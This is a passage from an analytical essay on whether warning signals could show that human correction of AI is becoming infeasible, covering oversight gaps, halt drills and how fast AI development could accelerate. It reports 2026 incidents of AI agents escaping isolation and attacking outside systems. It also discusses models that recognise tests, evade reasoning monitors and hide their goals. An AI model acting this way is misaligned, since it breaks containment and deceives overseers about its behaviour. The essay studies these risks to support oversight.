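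Simulations allow a cleaner test of the signals, because researchers know which runs collapse. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a simplified ocean model in which the flow of fresh water into the Atlantic rose over 800 years. It compared 50,000 runs that collapsed with 50,000 that did not. Variance and autocorrelation did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart, either 200 or 150 years before the collapse.

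A neural network trained on the runs did better. About a century before a collapse, it gave clearly higher probabilities of collapse to the runs that went on to collapse than to the others. It was less accurate when the fresh water arrived quickly, although training it on more scenarios helped. But it learned from a huge number of simulated collapses, and nobody has similar data on societies that lost control of AI.

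### Weak, masked and late signals

Warning signals can be tested on real honey bee colonies, some of which collapsed while others survived. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) ask whether the system could produce a given warning signal, whether the available measurements could reveal it, and whether it would help anyone tell which systems will collapse.

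In models of bee colonies, the colony recovers more slowly from disturbances as the death rate of foraging bees approaches a critical level, but detecting this in time is harder. In simulations, the signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of frequent measurements, while mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

For the third question, Proverbio and colleagues used temperature records from ten Italian hives. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, and five received treatment and survived. The score below is the chance that an indicator ranks a collapsing colony as more at risk than a surviving one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

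| Indicator | Daily averages | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 32% | 53% |
| Rising autocorrelation | 48% | 38% |
| Falling average temperature | 57% | 66% |

Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but the simplest indicator, a falling average temperature, was the most successful. Using it requires no theory of tipping points.

A signal may also stay hidden because researchers are measuring the wrong thing. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, consider a measurement that mixes the part of a system that is losing stability with parts that are not. If the weakening part initially accounts for 5 per cent of the measured variance and its recovery slows tenfold, its own variance rises tenfold, but the total rises by only 45 per cent. The signal may then emerge only when the threshold is very close. They conclude that the absence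 of a signal doesn't rule out an approaching transition.

Faster change also shortens the warning. In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) passed air through a metre-long tube containing a heated wire mesh. Once the heat passes a threshold, the air begins to oscillate violently, as can happen in a rocket engine. Pavithran and Sujith raised the mesh's voltage at different speeds and measured the time between the warning from autocorrelation and the start of the oscillations. That time was roughly proportional to the speed raised to the power −0.76, so doubling the speed cut the warning by about 40 per cent, and a tenfold increase would leave less than a fifth of it. The exponent is specific to this tube, and a model of the same process gave different ones, but faster change shortened the warning in the model too.

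### Which AI developments meet the conditions?

The method has five requirements:

- a state that someone can measure
- a restoring force, which brings the state back after a disturbance
- pressure that changes slowly compared with the recovery
- disturbances whose strength and pattern stay steady
- a long record, measured in the same way throughout.

The table applies them to five developments. The entries are rough judgements.

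| Development | Measurable state | Restoring force | Slow change | Steady disturbances | Long record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Spread of chips and model weights | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Political support for restraint | Yes, in polls | Weak | Sometimes | No | No |
| Hidden goals in an AI system | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
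| People's skill at a task | Yes | Yes, practice | In some jobs | In some jobs | Rarely |

The most basic obstacle is that AI development lacks a restoring force, so there is no recovery whose speed could be measured. When a new training method makes models better, their abilities don't drift back to the old level, and published weights don't become private again.

Looking for rising variance in such data would produce false alarms. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and its fluctuations stay at 10 per cent of the total, their variance grows more than sixfold a year, even though nothing has become less stable. Taking logarithms would remove that false alarm, but sales would still have no resting level to return to.

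AI also changes too fast for warning signals to work in many of the institutions that have to deal with it. The signals depend on an institution recovering much faster than the pressure on it changes, but a parliament may need years to recover from a crisis, while developers release stronger models every few months. The data requirement is just as hard to meet. By the formula above, a profession that takes a month to adjust to a disturbance would need about nine years of data, and ChatGPT is only four years old. Fang and colleagues note that even climate records are often too short or have too many gaps for these methods.

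The disturbances are not steady either. Product launches, court rulings and scandals differ in size and kind, and each new model can change the disturbances that follow. Ben-Yami and colleagues found that changing patterns of noise made some methods predict a collapse too early. Researchers also replace tests that have become too easy for models, so a change in the statistics may come from the new test.

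### Shocks, speed and concealment

Some of the most feared routes to a point of no return would give no such signal even with perfect data. If someone stole the weights of a dangerous model and published them, that would be a sudden shock rather than a gradual loss of stability. In the tipping equation, a shock of size 1 tips the system even when λ is zero and recovery is still fast, so measurements taken the day before would have shown a stable system.

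Rate-induced tipping can also come without this warning, because the resting state does not have to become unstable first. If AI systems began improving their successors within weeks, a regulator who collected data every quarter might take one measurement before the change and the next after it.

Deliberate concealment is a different problem, because the thing being measured can react to the measurement. A model that was hiding its goals would behave normally whenever its developers tested it, and would return to normal quickly after each attempt to provoke it. A company could smooth the figures it reports, which would lower their variance while the danger was rising. In the masked systems that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen studied, the signal eventually becomes detectable because it grows while the other fluctuations stay the same, but a model or company that notices a growing signal can hide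 more of it.

### Skills and institutions

The best candidate is the recovery of human skills or institutions after a disturbance. Practice provides a restoring force, people can measure performance, and an employer can create the disturbance on purpose. A hospital could turn off its diagnostic software for a few days every month and record how quickly its doctors return to their normal unaided accuracy. If the shortfall halves in two days, the recovery rate κ is about 0.35 a day. If halving takes six days when the test is repeated a year later, κ has fallen to about 0.12 a day. This measures recovery directly instead of inferring it from variance. A similar hospital that used no AI could serve as the control, like the second lake.

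Researchers have already measured how people perform after losing access to AI, both in Pedersen and colleagues' 2026 trial, which withdrew colonoscopy software from doctors in Norway, and in the study of Italian programmers during the ChatGPT ban. But each study followed only one interruption, so neither could show whether recovery was getting slower from one interruption to the next.

A drill that measures only skill might miss the danger, because in the enrichment paradox model the harder problem is staying away from AI. A useful drill would also record how many doctors turned the software off when they had a choice, and how many went back to working without it.

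Institutions are harder to test because serious disturbances are rare and no two are alike. Some routine work comes closer to meeting the conditions. Suppose an office can review 100 incident reports a week and normally receives 80. If a surge adds 60 reports, the office clears the backlog in three weeks. If it normally receives 95, clearing the same backlog takes 12 weeks, and at 100 the backlog never clears. Recovery slows as the office nears its limit, as the theory predicts. But the manager could tell that the limit was near by counting reports and staff, much as a hive's average temperature was more informative than its fluctuations. The office could also recover by hiring more reviewers, so slow recovery would indicate overload but not necessarily a point of no return.

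Hospital drills could also raise false alarms, because recovery might slow for other reasons, such as harder cases, tired staff or newly hired doctors. Nobody knows how often this would happen. Even if the doctors really were getting worse at working without AI, the drills would not show when they would become unable to do it. But the hospital would at least know how long its doctors currently take to adjust to losing AI, and the doctors would get some practice at working without it.

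## Which observable signs would show that correction is becoming infeasible?

Fluctuations in the data are unlikely to give much warning, but people can check directly whether the conditions for correction still hold. Somebody has to notice that an AI system is doing something wrong, and people then have to be able to stop it, willing to stop it, and able to manage without it afterwards. Losing any one of these conditions can make correction infeasible.

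### Danger and correctability

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous doesn't necessarily show that people can no longer correct it. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is very dangerous, but it would be fairly easy to correct if it ran in a single guarded building with a tested off switch. A mediocre system that decides welfare claims for a whole country is less dangerous, but it could be harder to correct if the officials who used to decide the claims have left.

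Capability benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, mainly measure how dangerous models could be, and companies' own thresholds do much the same. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development if capabilities of concern emerge before suitable safeguards exist. In November 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Ratings like these help a government judge how badly things could go, but not whether it could still do anything about the problem.

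A model's capability affects how easily it can be corrected, because a more capable model may be better at evading its monitors and harder to replace. But safeguards can improve at the same time, so a higher benchmark score doesn't show whether correction has become harder or easier.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies a method from safety engineering that studies control separately from danger. The method treats a system as a control structure, in which a controller gets information from sensors, forms a picture of what is happening and intervenes through actuators. Control can fail even when every component works as designed, for instance if the information arrives too late. Noticing a fault depends on the sensors and the controller's picture, stopping the system depends on the actuators, and being willing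 to stop it depends on the controller. A controller who couldn't manage without the system afterwards may never dare to switch it off.

Barrett and colleagues also describe a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines people's control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A capability benchmark would miss passive loss, because people could stop checking a model without the model itself changing.

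### Noticing a fault

AI companies are increasingly automating AI R&D, using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. This makes it harder to know whether anyone would notice a fault. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes fourteen metrics to track this automation and its effects. The paper's central concept is the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets.

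Suppose a company's AI systems write 1,000 changes to its code each week, of which 300 need careful review. The staff have time to review 250 but review only 200, leaving a gap of 100. A year later the systems write 3,000 changes a week, and 900 need review. Better tools now allow the staff to review 600, and they review 500. They review two and a half times as many changes as before, but the gap has grown from 100 to 400.

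Automation could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs, can be monitored constantly in ways human researchers would not accept, and can help review each other's work. Chan and colleagues don't predict which effect will be larger. The table sorts their metrics by what each would show about oversight.

| What it would reveal | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Nothing directly about oversight, only progress or the extent of automation | AI scores on research tasks; computation needed for a given level of performance; how companies divide their computing power between activities; computing's share of research spending |
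| How much oversight people could provide | Tests of whether monitors catch deliberate sabotage; staff surveys on how much AI helps |
| How much oversight people do provide | How researchers spend their time |
| Both of the above | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance |
| How much oversight AI research needs | Comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams; tests for misalignment; real attempts by AI systems to subvert research; lists of what AI systems may do without approval |
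| Both the need for oversight and its provision | AI use in high-stakes decisions; defects in AI-generated work |

Companies already publish many results from capability and misalignment tests. But they don't regularly publish most metrics on oversight, because they would first have to build the tools or surveys to collect them. Governments could request these figures in confidence and publish only industry totals, as Chan and colleagues recommend for the most sensitive metrics.

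AI use in high-stakes decisions is among the most sensitive signs that correction is becoming infeasible. Whenever a company approved something important, such as a large training run or the release of a model, it would survey its staff about whether AI had supplied the options, the analysis or the recommendation, and who had checked it. It would be alarming if managers adopted more and more AI recommendations unchanged while checking fewer of them. The answers could mislead because researchers may not want to admit how much they relied on AI. A survey also can't show whether the decisions were good.

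Counting the faults that escape review measures the gap more directly. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated work, record which parts people had reviewed, and count the faults found later. A rising share of faults found only after the work was in use would be alarming, especially if AI was also taking a larger part in high-stakes decisions. But a low count can mean either that the work is good or that nobody is finding the faults.

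An old statistical method can help estimate how many faults reviewers have missed. Two reviewers check the same work separately. If one finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. Together they found 46, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. Two copies of the same AI reviewer would probably overlook the same faults, which would make the estimate too low. Companies can also plant known faults in the work and count how many the reviewers catch.

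Data on how researchers spend their time is easier to collect, since software can record what they do on their screens, although employees may object. Software can't record how hard they are thinking, though. Total review hours can also mislead. If a team goes from spending 20 hours a week reviewing 100 changes to spending 25 hours reviewing 400, its total hours rise, but the time per change falls from 12 minutes to less than four. That fall would be alarming unless better tools had made shorter reviews just as effective.

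### When a model recognises a test

Noticing that correction is becoming infeasible also depends on tests that show how a model behaves outside testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document of test results published in November 2026, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to extracts published by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

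Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of tasks it believes are real and in 0.5 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, its developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.4 per cent. If a later version recognises 98 per cent of tests, the measured rate will fall to about 0.6 per cent. The model will seem more than twice as safe, though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

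Developers and outside testers usually look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises when it is being tested. An increase in these signs is a reason to trust the other test results less. A decrease is harder to interpret, because the model may have stopped recognising tests or only stopped writing that it does. Recognising a test also may not change how the model behaves. The most useful measure would be the difference in behaviour between recognised tests and real work, and a growing difference would be alarming. To measure it, developers need to monitor real work closely.

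OpenAI monitors such work, partly by having other models read the written reasoning. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's actual motives, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to lie in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* documentation warns customers that the checks can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

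### The incidents of 2026

Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents, AI models that carry out tasks on computers, had acted outside the limits set for them. In July, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Other OpenAI agents used government websites in ways nobody had asked for. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes how Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had reached real outside systems.

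The number of incidents is a poor sign by itself. *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* cites a study that found reports of AI systems deceiving users or evading safeguards increased fivefold between late 2025 and early 2026. More people were using agents and looking for such behaviour, so the behaviour itself may have grown by less. The count also depends on how carefully a company looks. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 escapes from test environments, according to EconoTimes. A company that looked less carefully would have found fewer.

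People also disagree about what the incidents mean. OpenAI had loosened the model's usual safeguards for the July test to see its full abilities. One person quoted by Scientific American said that the agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating, and had "not gone rogue". That is a fair objection to calling the attack a rebellion, but it matters less for correctability, because the isolation was supposed to hold regardless of why the agent attacked.

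How incidents are discovered is more informative. It would be alarming if outsiders or victims were increasingly the first to notice them. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models reached did not know until Anthropic told them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff found one escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents escaped again, undetected, two days later. The staff shut the agents down only after the attack on another company.

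*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an analysis of the company's own account, points out that an OpenAI team had already seen agents communicating with one another in late May, and decided not to halt the work or tell more senior people. A useful record would therefore include both how many faults people saw and how many warnings reached someone with the authority to stop the system.

### Being able to stop

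OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of them gained limited internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, described this as the company's second halt in three months. The pauses are good evidence that one company can stop and restart its own systems.

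The September incident also shows why people should time each stage of stopping a run separately. Fortune reported that in August OpenAI had set a target of 30 minutes for its monitors to raise an alert. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were to pause the work. In September the alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and that the run continued for another two and a half hours, about five times as long as the plan allowed, until someone stopped it by hand.

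OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitor sends the system the identity of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them afresh at every request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the research jobs it protects.

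Refusing requests when Control Room fails is a sound design, because an agent that disabled the off switch would also stop itself. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic monitor decides to intervene. With September's alert and acknowledgement times, stopping the run would have taken about 19 minutes if the person had ordered a halt immediately, and the agent would have been able to act for most of that time.

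The figure also covers only OpenAI's research systems. The company can withdraw its public products in other ways, but it cannot recall a model whose weights someone has published or stolen. Its pause also does not show that rivals could or would stop. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, and Axios wrote of the two companies in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that "neither is stopping". 北京商报 reports that Anthropic has since paused some non-essential training, which suggests that it can stop some of its work too. A government that wanted to halt every leading project at once would need similar evidence from all of them, and would also have to track chips that no known developer controls.

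Companies could produce that evidence by running unannounced drills in front of an inspector, who would record how long every job took to stop and whether any continued. If a company ordered 10,000 agents to stop and 99.9 per cent did, ten would still be running. It would be alarming if jobs took longer to stop with each drill, if the automatic stop failed again, or if managers exempted more and more systems because they were too important to interrupt. Drills could mislead if the agents had no reason to resist. OpenAI has its models try to break out of their isolated environments, and it could also have them try to defeat its off switch.

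### Being willing to stop

The recent pauses are also some evidence of willingness. OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that the companies might find it hard to agree. They also face a legal obstacle, because the industry's calls for a slowdown have helped to provoke an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

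These tests of willingness cost OpenAI fairly little. It kept selling ChatGPT and its paid service for developers during the September pause. Its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and OpenAI said it would not pass this on to customers. A correction that withdrew the products would cost far more. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, customers objected and it restored the model within days.

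The revenue that a halt would put at risk is therefore worth measuring. Investors and regulators could estimate it from companies' accounts by separating sales of existing models from income that depends on models nobody has trained yet. Heavy borrowing against future models would be alarming, because even a short delay could then threaten a company's survival. But revenue doesn't always lead companies to resist correction. A company with a profitable product also has a lot to lose from a disaster, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support limits on them.

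Lobbying is easier to follow because American law requires regular public reports. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023. The reports leave out donations to political campaigns, which can be far larger. Leading the Future, a political fund supported by AI investors and executives, started in 2025 with more than $100 million.

Total lobbying spending also doesn't show what a company lobbied for. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to help pace frontier AI development through incentives, monitoring and international collaboration. The total would combine spending in support of those measures with spending against them. The alarming change would be growth in lobbying specifically against governments' power to order a halt, and finding it would require reading the bills and the companies'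 positions on them.

Governments' record on regulating AI is mixed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. A year later he signed a weaker law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and the European Commission dropped a proposed law on AI liability the same year. But in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

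After the attack on Hugging Face, members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to PhoneArena's *Your worst AI fears have been confirmed*. It would require developers of advanced models to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let federal agencies do so if a catastrophe seemed close. A bill is much weaker evidence of willingness to act than a law. In September, according to Condon, Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

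Whether any government has the legal power to order a halt, and whether it has used that power after a serious incident, is a better measure of the ability to correct course than the number of AI laws. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine one that refuses. That power applies to models on the European market, so it would not stop someone from training a model elsewhere.

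It would be alarming if governments gave up such powers or left them unused after repeated grave incidents. But repealing a law doesn't always mean a government has become less willing to act. People who fear premature restriction may see the repeal as correcting a mistake, and a government that can drop a bad rule quickly may be more willing to try a new one in an emergency.

### Managing afterwards

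One way to test whether an organisation could manage without AI is to withdraw it temporarily and time the recovery. The hospital drill described earlier tracks changes in doctors' skill. A withdrawal drill for a whole service would also test its staffing, equipment and records.

An organisation would decide on the minimum service it must provide. It would then turn off its AI systems at a time most staff did not expect, and record how long it took to restore that minimum, how much work built up and how many errors people made. It should begin with work that can wait, and keep someone ready to turn the systems back on if people might be harmed.

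Suppose an office receives 1,000 benefit claims a day and handles all of them with AI. In a drill, managers turn the AI off, and the staff handle 400 claims on the first day and 50 more on each day after that. They reach the required minimum of 700 a day on day 7, with 2,850 claims already waiting. When the managers repeat the drill a year later, the staff start at 250 and improve by only 25 a day, so they reach 700 on day 19, with 9,675 claims already waiting. The office has become much less able to do without the AI, even if the AI has become no more dangerous.

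Even at the minimum, the backlog would grow by 300 claims a day. The office should therefore record how long it takes to provide the minimum and how long before it can keep up with new work. If it never keeps up, it can survive a short outage but not a permanent withdrawal.

Regulators of essential services are best placed to collect the results. Britain's financial regulators already require banks to decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate, and to test whether they can stay within that limit. The same approach could work for hospitals, power companies and welfare offices that use AI. AI companies should take part too, because they would need people who could investigate a faulty model without relying on it.

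There is no established series of drills in which people work with their AI systems turned off, so there is no recent figure to report. The closest examples are Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT and the 2026 trial by Pedersen and colleagues, which withdrew colonoscopy software from doctors in Norway, but both involved far lighter dependence than a society might have in ten years. It would be alarming if recovery took longer from one drill to the next, or if managers refused to hold another because they were now afraid to turn the systems off.

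An organization could do well in a drill without AI and still struggle in a real withdrawal. A hospital that loses its AI for a week can borrow staff from a nearby hospital, but not if every hospital loses its AI at the same time. An office might also switch to a rival company's model during the drill, which would show only that it can do without one supplier, not that it can do without AI. If a government withdrew AI from the people who defend computer networks, attackers could go on using models they had already downloaded, so cybersecurity drills should include mock attackers who keep their AI.

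### Which signs have a threshold?

OpenAI has proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before they build models beyond agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants the first shared check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. It treats a full safety case, a rigorous argument that the risk is acceptable, as a goal.

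None of the signs below has a threshold that companies and governments have agreed on. The last column gives the closest thing to one.

| Sign | Who could supply it | Latest value | Alarming change | Agreed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noticing** | | | | |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI companies | No regular public figure | Managers follow more AI advice and check less of it | None |
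| Defects that escape review | AI companies | No regular public figure | People find more faults only after the work is in use | None |
| Review time for each AI-written change | AI companies | No regular public figure | It falls without better tools | None |
| Awareness of being tested | Developers and outside testers | More signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra | Behaviour in tests and in real work moves further apart | None |
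| Who notices incidents first | Companies, victims and courts | OpenAI's own monitors, within 15 minutes, in September 2026 | Outsiders are first more often | None |
| **Stopping** | | | | |
| Time from alert to halt | AI companies, with inspectors | More than 2.5 hours in September 2026; OpenAI now gives 35 seconds from the decision | It lengthens, or automatic stops fail | None; OpenAI set itself 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause |
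| Developers that have shown they can halt | Inspectors | OpenAI has paused its most capable models; Anthropic has paused some training | Leading developers refuse drills | None |
| **Willingness** | | | | |
| Revenue at risk from a halt | Investors and regulators | Untested, since OpenAI's products kept running | Companies borrow against models they have not trained | None |
| Lobbying against powers to halt | Public filings, read alongside the bills | OpenAI's total for all federal lobbying was $1.76 million in 2024 | It grows | None |
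| Legal power to order a halt | Governments | The EU can seek a recall; members of the US House have introduced a bill | Governments repeal such powers, or never use them after grave incidents | None |
| **Managing afterwards** | | | | |
| Recovery time in withdrawal drills | Regulators of essential services | No established series | It lengthens, or managers refuse to hold drills | None; British banks set limits for their own services |

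## How early would warning come, compared with the time needed to respond?

A warning, however clear, can prevent the outcome only if its lead time is longer than the response time. The lead time runs from the first usable warning to the point of no return. The response time is how long people need to confirm the warning, decide on a correction and carry it out.

In an invented example, a sign appears 18 months before the point of no return. Researchers need 6 months to confirm it and 3 to publish their findings. Parliament then takes 12 months to pass a law, and regulators take 6 to enforce it. The total is 27 months, so the law takes effect 9 months too late. A minister with emergency powers who could have a working order in place 8 months after the first sign would have 10 months to spare.

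The 18 months also depend on how fast AI improves. If the sign and the point of no return each come at a certain level of AI capability, faster progress shortens the time between them.

| Speed of AI progress | Lead time | Law (27 months) | Emergency order (8 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 18 months | 9 months late | 10 months early |
| Twice as fast | 9 months | 18 months late | 1 month early |
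| Three times as fast | 6 months | 21 months late | 2 months late |

The law would come too late even if Parliament began work on the day the warning sign appeared, because passing and enforcing it would take all 18 months. The emergency order is quicker partly because the minister spends less time checking the evidence, which also makes it more likely to be a response to a false alarm.

### Lakes and fisheries

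In *Turning back from the brink*, the ecologists Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) applied this test to a model of a lake fishery that can collapse from overfishing by anglers or building along the shore. Managers can limit angling quickly but can restore a shoreline only gradually. They found that limits on angling could still work after the collapse had begun, whereas shoreline restoration had to start long before it. The statistical warning signals rose sharply only once the collapse was under way, which was often too late.

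*Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems* (Contamin and Ellison, 2009) gives figures for both how early warning would come and how long a response would take. In its model, phosphorus from either a factory pipe or fertiliser in the surrounding soil builds up in a clear lake until the sediment starts releasing its own store, and the lake turns murky with algae. The paper compares several responses. The fastest began at once and ended the pollution within two years. In the slowest, managers waited ten years and then took another fifty to cut the pollution by half.

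| Source of phosphorus | Warning needed for the fastest response | Warning needed for the slowest response | Warning the best indicators gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory pipe | No more than 30 years | 30 years | Up to 40 years |
| Farm soil | At least 35 years | At least 70 years | Up to 5 years |

The same indicators that passed the test for the pipe failed it badly for the soil. Farm pollution varies more from year to year, which hides the signal, and the soil goes on leaking phosphorus for decades after farmers stop adding any, so a quick decision wasn't enough. These results come from one model with a steady rise in pollution, but in general the time needed to respond includes the time a correction takes to work. Late action still had some value, because the lake recovered sooner if managers acted sooner.

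A company that stops its own AI agents cuts off the source at once, like closing a pipe. Published weights and well-known algorithms are more like the phosphorus in the soil, because they continue to have effects after their developers stop releasing new ones.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a general reason to expect warnings to come late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

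Collingridge's dilemma affects both the warning time and the response time. Evidence of harm comes largely from widespread use, so it arrives late and leaves little time to respond. Widespread use also creates customers, suppliers and habits that slow the response. In Arthur's example, establishing the better technology cost about seven times as much once 100 people had chosen the other one.

A good theory can warn of harm before anyone observes it. Molina and Rowland worked out that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and British scientists reported the loss over Antarctica eleven years later. AI researchers have no theory that good, but they can test a model before releasing it and replace most software quickly. These advantages are smaller if the dangerous use takes place inside the company that built the model, before release.

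### How long news takes to travel

In 2026, news of several incidents took months to reach the people who might have had to respond. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A three-month delay would use up a sixth of the lead time in the invented example, or half if AI progress were three times as fast.

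Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe a similar delay in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They want a halt to AI development, but their dates are easy to check. OpenAI's agents began escaping their limits in May and were attacking other companies by July. OpenAI first described the incidents publicly at the end of July, and in August the public learned that they were worse than that account had implied.

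Warnings can also reach the public late when a company invites outside review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the models Anthropic had sixteen weeks earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

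The public version of Anthropic's report was also more reassuring than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. Someone watching for a doubling would have drawn different conclusions from the two versions.

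### How AI could speed up its own development

The lead time could shrink most if AI systems took over improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper focuses on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years.

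The mechanism is a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. If a system as good as an expert cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ.

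More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. The balance depends on r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, the growth rate of software quality is

c × A^(λ − β)

where A is the quality of the software and c is a constant. Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. If r is 1, the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and progress keeps a steady pace. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

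Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. With these figures, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

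The table extends this calculation to other values of r, with the same β and first doubling. The last column uses the earlier hypothetical warning, which gives 18 months at today's pace, or four doublings. It assumes that the sign appears on the day AI takes over all the research.

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Lead time of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Never; the pace halves in about 19 months | 25 months |
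| 1 | Never; the pace stays the same | 18 months |
| 1.2 | 31 months | 15 months |
| 1.39 (the average) | 17 months | 13 months |
| 1.9 | 9 months | 9 months |

In every row, the emergency order would come in time but the law would come too late. The order's margin depends on when the sign appears, though. If r is 1.39 and the sign appears a year after full automation, it would leave less than five months to respond, and the order would also come too late.

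### What could slow it down

The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals for the three areas run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third rules out a slowdown. Computing power also grew rapidly in the years the data cover, and some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates also leave out some kinds of improvement, such as better methods for the later stages of a model's training, which would make them too low.

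The formula can't hold for long, because with the average figures, progress would become infinitely fast after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

Other frictions could matter sooner:

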